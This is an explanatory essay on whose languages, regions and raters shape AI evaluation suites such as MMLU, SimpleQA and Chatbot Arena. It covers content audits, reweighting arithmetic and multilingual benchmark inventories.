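# Whose perspectives and populations are represented in AI evaluation suites

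## What an evaluation suite is and what it means for one to be representative

An evaluation suite is a set of tests whose results developers, researchers or governments report together as evidence about an AI system. A suite might include exam questions in medicine and law, programming tasks, and prompts that test whether the system will help with a crime or insult a user. AI companies publish the results when they release a model, and customers and regulators use them to judge what the model can do and how safe it is.

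No suite can test everything, so whoever assembles one has to decide which skills and harms it covers, which languages it uses, whose answers count as correct and which people take part. Research on representation in AI evaluation examines which people and uses these decisions leave out, and whether the omissions change what readers can conclude from the scores.

### From one question to a published score

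*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a well-known test of academic and professional knowledge with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question in the professional medicine section describes a 33-year-old man whose surgeon tied off several bleeding vessels in the left side of his neck during an operation for thyroid cancer. The man's calcium concentration is now 7.5 mg/dL, and the test-taker has to choose which of four vessels the surgeon damaged.

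A single question, task or prompt of this kind is called an item. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the items in the medicine section from free online practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. The answer key lists the answers that count as correct. For this item, it gives one letter from A to D.

The question about the thyroid patient is one of 14,079 in the final test set. The researchers gave each model the question with its four options and took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. They then applied a metric, a rule for turning answers into a number. Their metric was accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's letter matches the answer key. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, reached 43.9%, against 25% for random guessing.

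Judging whether GPT-3's score of 43.9% is good requires a human baseline, the score of a group of people on the same test, and the answer depends on which group is used. GPT-3 did better than crowd workers without special training, who scored 34.5%, but far worse than experts. Candidates at the 95th percentile of the real medical licensing examination get about 87%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance across all subjects at roughly 89.8%, with some guesswork where exam statistics were missing. Human scores also differ widely between groups on GPQA, a later test in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field score 65% on it, while skilled people from outside the field score 34%, even with web access and more than 30 minutes on average.

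When an item has no textbook answer, its answer key depends on raters, the people who label items or judge a system's answers. MMLU's moral scenarios come from an earlier dataset called ETHICS, introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote many of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The contributors were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. In the part on well-being, workers ranked events from the viewpoint of "a typical person from the US". The researchers deliberately avoided divisive topics and named more languages and countries as future work. Their procedure gives a clean answer key, but it also removes the items on which people's moral views differ.

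A set of items with a scoring rule becomes a benchmark when researchers adopt it as a shared way to compare systems. This is close to the definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). A suite is a collection of benchmarks, although usage is loose and MMLU, with its 57 subjects, could be called either. The vocabulary was still unsettled in January 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for public comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on which other terms the field should standardize.

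### Four choices and two populations

Building an evaluation suite means choosing, deliberately or not, which capabilities, harms, languages and people to include. MMLU tests exam-style knowledge in English. It does not test whether a model will insult a user or help someone plan an attack. The people who shaped it include American exam writers, the students who collected the questions, the raters of the moral scenarios and the crowd workers who answered questions for the human baseline.

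All of these people are source users, meaning that their writing or judgments went into the test. The target population is the people and settings to which readers apply the score. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, explain the difference with a case much like the thyroid question. A benchmark made of professional medical exam questions may have good documentation of where the questions came from. If a developer uses it to evaluate a system for clinicians in many countries, that documentation gives no reason to think the score applies in all of them. Nayeem and Rafiei examined the documentation of 16 text and image resources. All 16 described the source users in a form that a reader could inspect, and none did so for the target users. Because the finding concerns only what the makers wrote down, a test could still work well for a population they never named, but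 a reader would have no way of knowing.

### Construct validity and the case against "general" benchmarks

Psychologists faced a related problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* sets a stricter standard, requiring that the quality exist independently of the test and that differences in it cause the differences in responses. A model might do badly on a medical item because it lacks medical knowledge or because it does not recognize a unit of measurement, but only the first failure should count in a score for medical knowledge.

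Raji and colleagues greatly influenced the current debate about AI benchmarks by applying this idea to tests of "general" ability. They compare such tests to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book, where Grover walks through rooms that supposedly hold everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and its last door, labeled "Everything Else", opens onto the outdoors.

Raji and colleagues argue that if a benchmark measured general language understanding, its tasks would have been chosen systematically, based on some theory of what understanding involves. The team behind GLUE, a leading English-language benchmark of 2018, instead asked colleagues informally for ideas and received 30 proposals. They narrowed these to eight or nine, partly using practical criteria such as licensing and file formats. ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, has a comparable problem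 with geographic coverage, since about 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues add that benchmarks with a reputation for generality become targets for a whole field and are cited in marketing as proof of real-world ability. In their view, adding more to these benchmarks would not help. They recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, together with other methods such as audits and error analysis.

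The weaker part of this argument is that benchmarks are finite, since a finite exam can still support a conclusion about a wider skill if its questions are well chosen. The stronger part is that benchmark items are chosen for convenience, and the evidence for this has grown. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It found that 12.3% used only items from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27% used some such items. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

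### Four senses of "representative"

Test makers often answer such criticism by calling their data representative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word through more than a century of use and concluded that it "can rarely stand alone". Several of its meanings matter for AI evaluation, and they can conflict.

The most familiar sense of "representative" is proportional match, where each group's share of the sample equals its share of the population. In the 1890s the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed that a government could survey part of a population if the part was an "approximate miniature" of the whole. An evaluation suite that is representative in this sense would take 80% of its items from a region where 80% of its target population lives.

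Coverage is a different aim, which requires enough items from every relevant group to show how the system performs for it. This usually means taking more items from small groups than their share of the population warrants. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, show why the two aims conflict. One of their measures of coverage is entropy, C = −Σ s_g log s_g, where s_g is the share of the sample that comes from group g. With two groups and logarithms to base 2, C reaches its maximum of 1 when each group supplies half the items. A miniature of a population that splits 80 to 20 has a C of 0.72. Such a sample is useful for estimating the average result across the population, while coverage helps an evaluator find the groups that a system fails. Entropy is limited as a measure of coverage because it depends on how many items each group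 has and ignores how varied those items are.

People also call something representative when they regard it as typical. Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 book *Middletown* because they wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also chose it for its small Black and foreign-born population, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and left Black residents out of their results. Many readers took the book as a portrait of the whole country. The "typical person from the US" in the ETHICS instructions is a similar construct, because each worker has to imagine who that person is.

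Finally, a representative can be someone who acts with a group's authority. In 1862 the magazine *American Agriculturist* called on its readers in every town to select a man of good judgment to report on the local crops. The reporters were supposed to know more than their neighbours, so they didn't need to be typical of them. After problems with accuracy, the US Department of Agriculture moved in the 1920s to reports from individual farmers on their own farms, and eventually to random sampling. Chasalow and Levy note that the farmers lost something in this change, because a random sample involves them without their having chosen anyone. An evaluation suite is representative in this sense if a community has picked or authorized the people who write or approve the tests. Including text from members of the community, however much, does not meet this condition.

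The word "representative" also lends a dataset authority when nobody has specified what the word means. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the documentation of a 2021 dataset, a sample of Wikipedia passages that its makers called "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

### Hate speech in Portuguese

*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a test that meets one of these standards and misses another. A company that wants to detect hate speech in Portuguese wherever people speak it uses a random sample of Portuguese social media posts as a test. The sample accurately reflects what people post, and most of it is Brazilian. In Brazil the word "bicha" is a slur, while in Portugal it means a queue. A classifier that blocks every sentence with the word could do well on this test and still delete harmless posts from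 Portugal about waiting in line. The sample might also contain too few posts from Angola and Mozambique to give reliable results for those countries.

The company could instead consult experts on each variety of Portuguese and collect the different forms that hate speech takes in each. Bergman and colleagues call this subject-domain representation. In their hypothetical example, Portugal has ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, so the test might need ten times as many hateful samples from Portugal, even though Brazil has far more people. Such a test would cover the forms of hate speech well, but the share of correct answers would no longer estimate how often the classifier is right on ordinary traffic. The company could also build this test without anyone in Mozambique having agreed to its definition of hate speech.

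The example also matters for deciding who belongs in the target population. Bergman and colleagues emphasize data subjects, the people whose words, faces or bodies a system processes. They are often not the system's users. When a doctor uses a program that reads X-rays, for example, an error harms the patient.

### Reasons for representation, and its costs

Bergman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reason for wanting representative evaluations. The instrumental reason is that a broader test finds more failures before release. Their evidence includes Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis systems by skin tone and gender, after which the gaps between groups narrowed in the audited companies' systems. The intrinsic reason is that people may have a right to have their experiences, views and welfare taken into account, whether or not this improves the product. A company can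 meet the instrumental aim with data gathered without asking anyone, but it is hard to see how that would honour a right to be heard.

In a sample of 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets and benchmarks, Bergman and colleagues found three that explicitly considered groups of people when building the dataset. A quarter of the papers made claims about diversity.

Bergman and colleagues describe several difficulties and drawbacks of making evaluations more representative. The data may not exist, or a community may not want outsiders to have it. Appearing in a dataset usually means submitting to some surveillance, so a fairer test of face recognition requires more scans of people who may have good reason to object to the technology. Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, have no single use, so an evaluator cannot settle in advance which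 groups and situations matter. A better evaluation also mainly benefits whoever owns the system, and the people whose data it uses gain no say over whether the system should exist. Bergman and colleagues treat presence in a dataset as the lowest level of representation and control by the community as the highest. A test also becomes less representative as language and populations change.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

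An overall score is a weighted average of a model's scores on different groups of items. If a_g is the model's score on the items from group g, and w_g is that group's weight, then the overall score is S = Σ w_g a_g, with weights that add up to 1. When an evaluator simply counts correct answers across all items, each group's weight is its share of the items, which may reflect only which questions were easy to find.

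Suppose two models take a test with items from two regions. Region 1 supplies 85% of the items but has only 20% of the target population.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Overall, test weights (0.85 and 0.15) | Overall, population weights (0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 84 | 58 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 78.5 | 72 |

Model A wins on the published test by 5.5 points but loses by 14 when the weights match the population, even though both models' answers are the same. The lead switches from Model A to Model B when region 1's weight falls below two thirds. Reweighting can reverse the ranking only if each model is better in one of the regions, because a model that is ahead in both stays ahead under any weights.

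Proportional weights are not always the right choice, either. An evaluator who cares most about the worst-served group would look at the two regional scores separately and prefer Model B, because its lower score is 70, compared with 50 for the other model.

New weights cannot help if a group has no items. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the arithmetic. Let W be the share of the target population that the benchmark excludes. Model A's true lead is then (1 − W) times its lead on the part that the benchmark kept, plus W times its lead on the excluded part. If the test above had no items from region 2, W would be 0.8 and the only visible result would be Model A's 10-point lead in region 1. The ranking reverses if Model A's lead is more than 12.5 points (10 divided by 0.8) smaller on the excluded part than on the kept part. In the example it is 30 points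 smaller, going from 10 points ahead to 20 behind. The evaluator can calculate the 12.5-point threshold from the published test, but can learn the 30-point difference only by testing in region 2. Li measured one such reversal among 15 pairs of models on a real benchmark of relations between words.

Having a few items from a group is only slightly better. If region 2 had 15 items and a weight of 0.8, one more right or wrong answer there would move a model's overall score by more than 5 points. Statistical models can describe this uncertainty, and in February 2026 NIST published a method for estimating accuracy beyond a test's fixed items. But these methods cannot supply the kinds of question that nobody wrote. Bergman and colleagues make the same point about weighting, which in effect copies the items a group already has.

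A suite can also include many items about a population and still represent it poorly. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found in *Whose Facts Count?* that 2.7% of the 4,326 items in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, stem from one rater's preoccupation with the founding dates of places in Colombia. Colombia has less than 1% of the world's people, so these items, about 117 in all, over-represent it by a simple count. Giving them more weight would increase a model's credit for knowing founding dates but would not test its knowledge of the rest of Colombian life.

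## Inspecting test questions: conventions, places and kinds of fact

Researchers find patterns like the cluster of Colombian questions through content audits. They count how often some feature appears in a test's items, either by hand or with a program. Audits need no AI model because they examine only the questions and answer keys. Kraft and colleagues, for instance, looked for imbalances of gender, religion and geography in question-answering benchmarks.

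### How a content audit works

An auditor first defines a signal, a feature that a person or program can recognize in a test item. To check whether a test follows American writing conventions, the auditor might treat "color" as an American signal and "colour" as the alternative, then search every item for both. The match rate is the share of items that contain either signal. The American share is A / (A + O), where A is the number of American signals and O the number of alternatives. If 100 of 1,000 items contain one signal each and 90 of these are American, the American share is 90%. But the match rate is only 10%, so the auditor can't tell from this search which conventions the other 900 items follow.

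To judge whether a share of 90% is too high, the auditor then needs to compare it with a reference, such as the proportion of the target population who spell the word that way.

Some features require judgment, such as whether a question assumes a Western reader. Two coders therefore label the same items independently, and the auditor checks how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when most items get the same label. For example, two coders who each marked 10% of items as Western at random would agree on about 82% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If the coders actually agreed on 90% of items, kappa would be 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

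### American habits in English-language tests

Nayeem and Rafiei audited 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images, using a framework with seven dimensions. Three concern content: which conventions of spelling and measurement a resource follows, which countries it mentions, and how those mentions relate to national wealth. Three more concern people: who produced the content, who labelled it, and which users the scores should inform. The seventh is whether the scoring rule accepts different ways of writing the same answer.

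A program searched every item in the 11 text benchmarks for conventions of spelling, date format, 12-hour or 24-hour time, and units of measurement. American forms were the majority in every benchmark. They made up 62.4% of the matches in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 94.4% in TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

The match rate, which Nayeem and Rafiei call coverage, varies much more. Only 6% of the items in WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, contain any of the signals, compared with 27% in MMLU and 78% in DROP, a test of reading comprehension with arithmetic. TruthfulQA's 94.4% is based on fewer than 8% of its items.

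Spelling accounts for part of the result. When Nayeem and Rafiei excluded spelling, American forms kept their majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks, including MMLU (66.9%). The exceptions were MMLU-Pro (47.3%), the harder successor to MMLU; MedQA (44.3%); and ARC-Challenge (22.5%), a set of school science questions.

These signals are weak evidence about who wrote a test. American science lessons also use metric units, so an American may well have written a question in kilograms. The program counts "7 pm" and "5 miles" as American, although people in Britain write both. The audit also lacks a reference population. Nayeem and Rafiei's measure of skew is zero when American and other forms are equally common, but they do not estimate what mix users of these systems would produce.

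### What a different spelling can cost

Unfamiliar conventions in an answer key can lower a system's score if the scoring rule compares wording. Many benchmarks avoid this problem. MMLU and ARC-Challenge score the letter of the chosen option, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores a number. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore ran their scoring experiment on DROP and TruthfulQA, whose scoring can compare text.

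For DROP, answers that had earned full credit were rewritten with a different spelling or date order but the same meaning. Under exact match, which requires the whole answer to agree with the key after some tidying, the share marked correct fell from 100% to 33.3%. Under token F1, a more lenient rule that gives partial credit for shared words, the average fell from 100% to 77.2%. The rewritten dates lost nothing under token F1, because "21 April 2025" contains the same words as "April 21, 2025". The respelled answers lost 45.7 points on average.

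The drop to 33.3% comes from only 12 pairs of answers to 11 questions. Nayeem and Rafiei began with 23 candidates and removed 11 whose original wording did not get full credit, so the selection guaranteed a starting score of 100%. Four of the 12 rewritten answers still matched. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 36 to 92 points. The experiment did not test any AI model or estimate how many of DROP's thousands of questions have an answer that people could spell or date differently. It shows that the official scoring rule can reject a correct answer, but the effect on a model's overall score might be very small.

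The TruthfulQA experiment used 33 pairs from 25 questions and had a milder result. The scorer checks whether an answer is closer to a correct reference than to any incorrect one. Measured by shared single words, average similarity to the closest correct reference fell from 100 to 88.9, but the share of answers judged correct stayed at 97%. When making the pairs, Nayeem and Rafiei had to discard four rewritings that altered a name, three of which respelled the drink brand Flavor-Aid.

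### Countries in image captions

In the audit of image collections, a program searched each caption and its accompanying text for 3,413 names of countries, nationalities and cities. It gave a country four points for its own name, three for a nationality such as "Japanese" and two for a city, then assigned the caption to the country with the most points. The United States came first in four of the five collections, with 13.6% to 21.2% of the captions that the program could assign. In the fifth, CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%, possibly because the collection contains repeated material.

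A country's share of captions closely follows its share of economic output. Across the five collections, the average correlation between the two was 0.78 on logarithmic scales. Output alone accounted for 61% of the variation between countries, compared with 25% for population. Shares also vary by language. In a separate comparison of Wikipedia captions, the American share was 20.0% in English but 8.5% in a balanced sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The ten largest economies still received 53.5% of the assigned captions in the balanced sample.

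Some of these shares come from very few captions. In RedCaps, a collection from the discussion site Reddit, the program assigned two captions each to Canada, China, Germany and India. A caption that mentions Paris also doesn't show where the photographer stood or who will use the system.

A bigger difficulty is that these collections are mainly training data. Nayeem and Rafiei describe DataComp1B as a web training corpus and CC12M as a point of comparison for pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. The link with economic output is therefore evidence about the data image models learn from. It could carry over to tests made from the same sources, but the audit did not cover such tests.

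The same mixture affects the finding about undocumented target users. Two doctoral students, one of them an author of the study, scored the documentation of all 16 resources from 0 to 2 on six criteria. Every resource got a 1 for target users, meaning that its makers mentioned an intended use or audience but provided nothing to check it against. That is a fair criticism of MMLU, but it is less clear what a training collection should document here, since it has no scores that could describe a group of people. The coders agreed on this criterion every time, but kappa is undefined for it because when both coders give every item the same label, chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

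### Facts with a single answer

An audit can also count questions by the kind of knowledge they test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has strict rules for its questions that make scoring easy. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and its writer had to link to a supporting web page. A second person then answered the question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched.

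Wei and colleagues state that SimpleQA covers only short questions with one verifiable answer. Zahra and colleagues argue that this format favours knowledge in written records. One question, for example, asks in which year the municipality of Sonsón in Colombia was founded. The answer is an official date, but the history of the people who lived there before the municipality existed is harder to fit into the format. This is a good argument about what the format can measure, but it is not an objection to testing dates. The dispute is about treating the score as a measure of what a model knows in general.

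Zahra and colleagues scored all 4,326 questions on a rubric with six dimensions. The dimensions come from research on culturally responsive evaluation, in which evaluators ask whose knowledge and values an evaluation reflects. Each question gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each dimension, and more points mean a larger cultural deficit. A program scored every question using simple rules, and two people coded a sample of 52 for comparison.

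| Dimension | Items with 1 or 2 points | Agreement between the two coders (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a Western reference point | 13.9% | 0.44 |
| Evidence mainly or only in English | 100% | 0.57 |
| Demands a single truth | 24.0% | 0.94 |
| Presents individuals as the sole agents | 6.7% | −0.24 |
| Global South absent or in a colonial frame | 7.9% | −0.40 |
| Excludes oral or community knowledge | 12.9% | 0.76 |

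The average deficit was 1.78 out of a possible 12. More than half of that came from the dimension on English evidence, where every question received 1 point, which the rubric defines as evidence that is primarily in English but has alternatives. Zahra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every question requires English-language verification, which would call for a 2. They also count 159 source links to Wikipedia in languages other than English. The program also gave 1 point to all 600 chatbot prompts in the second part of their study, although about a quarter of those were not in English. The human coders cannot have given every item a 1, because alpha is undefined when all scores are identical.

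The scores for a single truth have the opposite problem, because the program detected this feature in only 24% of the questions even though OpenAI required every question to have one indisputable answer. On two other dimensions, individualism and the treatment of the Global South, the coders agreed less often than chance would predict, even after meeting to reconcile their disagreements. Zahra and colleagues accept that these two dimensions need further work, and until that is done, the percentages for them are weak evidence.

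Zahra and colleagues also wrote a comparison test of 50 items, ten in each of five areas such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics. Its average deficit was 0.64, compared with 1.78 for SimpleQA, and they present this as evidence that the rubric can detect more inclusive questions. But the same team designed the rubric and chose the items to include features that score well on it. All 50 items received 0 for English evidence, so that dimension accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point difference. On the other five dimensions together, SimpleQA averages 0.78 and the comparison test 0.64.

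### The Colombian municipalities

The count of Colombian questions is much more reliable than the rubric, because anyone can repeat it. Zahra and colleagues count 117 founding dates among 128 questions about Colombia. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) had already reported 119 founding dates.

The cluster raises the apparent coverage of the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Zahra and colleagues found 362 questions that refer to it, or 8.4% of SimpleQA. Removing the Colombian founding dates leaves 245 questions, or 5.7%. Removing all 128 Colombian questions, 11 of which are about something else, leaves 234, or 5.41%.

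Zahra and colleagues also report that the remaining Global South questions have a higher average deficit (1.60) than questions about the Global North (0.83). A mean of 0.83 is impossible on their scale, where every item gets at least 1 point for English evidence. Their three geographic groups add up to all 4,326 questions, although they say they excluded the Colombian ones. The difference may be real, but these figures do not establish it.

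The attribution of the founding-date questions to one contributor is plausible because they follow one pattern, but it is an inference, since OpenAI released no identifiers for SimpleQA's question writers. The writing rules help explain why there are so many of these questions. Each question needed a single, unchanging answer with a written source, and a founding date meets those requirements. Writers also had to show that at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, and the founding years of small towns are hard to recall. The published rules set no limit on how often a writer could use the same pattern.

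Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, cleaned up SimpleQA in several steps. They first made sure that no two questions shared a source page, which cut the set from 4,326 questions to 3,095. They then compared the questions by meaning and by wording and removed near-duplicates, leaving 2,664. In their published examples, they kept the question about the municipality of Tipacoque and removed those about Motavita and Turbo. They also removed some of the eight questions about codes for Indian transport offices and some of the seven about episodes of *South Park*.

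Later steps removed questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages, balanced answer types and topics, corrected errors and dropped some easy questions. The final version has 1,000 questions. Haas and colleagues did not balance it by country. Their method reduces the weight of Colombian founding dates but adds no new questions.

### Languages on Chatbot Arena

Some evaluations have no fixed questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes. An auditor can still count the languages visitors write in.

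Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of one million, and found that 76.3% were in English, compared with an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users. Chinese made up 1.8% of the conversations, against 19.4% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. The sample's share of English seems accurate, since *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 of the dataset's conversations as English.

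The conversations are old, however, and many are not comparisons between models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected them for *LMSYS-Chat-1M* between April and August 2023. Their website also let people talk to one model at a time, and the dataset includes those conversations. Almost half of the million conversations were with Vicuna-13B, and the released data contain no votes. Zahra and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking reflects the preferences of English-speaking early adopters therefore goes beyond their evidence.

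The mix of languages has also changed. LMArena (2025), which ran the site, reported that slightly more than half of the voting data from a new version of the site, collected between late May and late July 2025, were in English.

The reference figures are uncertain too. Zahra and colleagues credit the 25.9% to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but the same figure appears in Internet World Stats' *Internet World Users by Language* (2020), dated 31 March 2020. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI), using a different method, estimates in *Results for Top Languages by Category of Indicator* (2022) that English speakers are about 15% of internet users. English is heavily over-represented on either estimate, even in the 2025 data. But the language of a prompt is only a rough guide to who wrote it, because a Hindi speaker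 in Delhi may write to a chatbot in English.

### From counts to scores

A count can show that a group or topic is present in a test and how concentrated the items are. It doesn't show whether this affects the results, though it can sometimes set a limit on the effect. Knowing all of the Colombian founding dates rather than none would raise a model's accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. That could matter when comparing models with close scores, such as GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, which scored 52.3 and 51.9 on SimpleQA Verified.

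The cluster may have had little effect on scores. Haas and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1% on the original test and 54.4% after they removed duplicate sources and similar questions, which made up more than a third of the total. But when they chose which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred ones that three other models had answered wrongly. Keeping harder questions could have lowered the score enough to hide a rise from the removals.

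There is stronger evidence that the mix of languages matters on Chatbot Arena. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 comparisons between 52 models in 116 languages in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. When they ranked the models separately for each language family, the top five models moved 5 to 14 places on average from their overall positions. Grok-4, one of the five, ranked last in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this movement may be noise, since rankings based on fewer votes are less stable. But a language count alone could not have revealed it, because people who write in different languages might have preferred the same models.

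Counts are also poor evidence of motive. Zahra and colleagues describe the Colombian questions as one rater's "preoccupation", while Haas and colleagues suspect badly designed incentives. Someone who has to produce many difficult questions has a good reason to reuse a pattern that works, whether or not they are interested in Colombia, so the number of questions would be the same either way.

Counting questions also doesn't show how many would be enough, since that depends on the purpose of the test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer test of factual recall, built from questions that reflect the interests of many users and have answers in Wikipedia. Relative to world population, SimpleQA has far too few questions about the Global South. If the reference is instead what current users ask about, the right number depends only on the people who already use these systems.

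## Counting languages, tasks and translations

A content audit examines the questions inside a test. Researchers compile an inventory to find out which languages and skills have tests at all. It records the same details about many benchmarks, such as their languages, their tasks and whether their items are translations.

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) inventoried 51 public benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They found candidates through literature searches, leaderboards and online repositories. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to extract details and supporting passages from each benchmark's paper, and people then checked the output. The 51 benchmarks contain 242 datasets in 219 languages.

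Some benchmarks share datasets, because 22 of the 51 are collections made partly or wholly from existing material. Counting a shared dataset every time it appears would exaggerate coverage, so Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each combination of a dataset and a language once. A reading test in Hindi and Tamil counts as two dataset-language pairs, however many benchmarks include it.

### Why the unit matters

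Translations from English make up 35% of the datasets but 56% of the dataset-language pairs. The second figure is higher because translated datasets tend to cover more languages. Belebele, a translated reading test in 122 language varieties, counts as one dataset but more than 100 pairs. The share of datasets shows how often test makers rely on translation, while the share of pairs is closer to the proportion of translated tests that speakers of a given language will find.

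The number of languages also depends on what counts as a separate language. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, has natively written items in 136 language varieties, or 113 if regional varieties and different scripts of the same language count as one.

In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks were not translated. This largely agrees with the inventory by Uppadhyay and colleagues when the units are similar, since they found that test makers wrote most datasets (53%) from scratch. The 61.4% result seems to contradict the 56% figure, but Wu, Wang and colleagues counted papers and left out datasets for testing machine translation.

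Wu and colleagues also excluded English-only benchmarks. English still came first, with nearly 1,000 appearances, because so many benchmarks test it alongside another language. Chinese, Spanish, French and German were also near the top. Hindi and Swahili are among the most frequent languages in the newer inventory. At least 14 of its 51 benchmarks are specifically for Indian languages, and its compilers work at Microsoft Research India and the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar. Hindi's high position may therefore partly reflect which benchmarks the compilers knew about.

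### Resource levels

Uppadhyay and colleagues compared languages with more and less digital data using a scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The scale sorts languages into six levels based on how many labelled datasets each has in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages it has. The Wikipedia count is a proxy for the amount of unlabelled text that developers can train on.

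| Level | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

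The levels describe available data and are a poor guide to how many people speak a language. Joshi and colleagues compare an official language that had 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles with another that had 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. "Low-resource" is a looser term that writers apply inconsistently. Safety researchers often use it for Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers and is at level 3 on this scale.

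### Many languages, few tasks

About 65% of the languages in the 2026 inventory are at levels 0 and 1, and only 5% are at level 5. These shares overstate the coverage of languages with little data. The ten languages that Uppadhyay and colleagues place at level 5 account for 360 pairs, an average of 36 each, while all the level 0 languages together account for 178.

Languages at lower levels are also tested on fewer kinds of tasks. The median level 5 language has tests in 14 of 15 task categories, while the 160 languages at levels 0 to 2 typically have tests in one to three. At level 0, translation makes up 29% of the pairs, and sentiment analysis and other classification make up another 25%. Coding, safety and following instructions make up about 1% each. A developer could truthfully report results in a hundred languages but, for many of them, know only how well the model translates.

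Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 36% of the languages each appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check results for those languages against a second dataset. They also give the number as 48 of 219 languages, which would be 22%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but even the lower one means that dozens of languages have only one dataset.

Safety tests are especially scarce in this inventory, with roughly 25 pairs. The real number is probably higher, since safety makes up 7% of the pairs at level 5, or about 25 at that level alone. The inventory also omits many safety benchmarks. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks relevant to multilingual safety, 27 of which test safety directly. One of them, RTP-LX, covers toxic text in 28 languages and is not among the inventory's 51. Seven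 of the 27 focus mainly on low-resource languages. Safety coverage of these languages is therefore thin by either count, but Uppadhyay and colleagues overstate the gap when they call it "effectively nonexistent".

Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks report details such as the origin, ethnicity or education of the people who labelled their items. For the other 43, a reader cannot tell whose judgments the answer key contains, even if the language is listed. Seventeen of the 51 report what the labellers were paid.

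### Breadth and local grounding

A test is locally grounded if it reflects the knowledge and customs of the people who speak its language. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the datasets covering the most languages relied most on translation and were the least locally grounded. The best-grounded datasets covered few languages.

Cost explains much of this. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions to work together. Mustafa and Wu report that professionals earned $19 to $54 an hour to rework RTP-LX's items for each language. Running an existing English test through a translation program is much cheaper.

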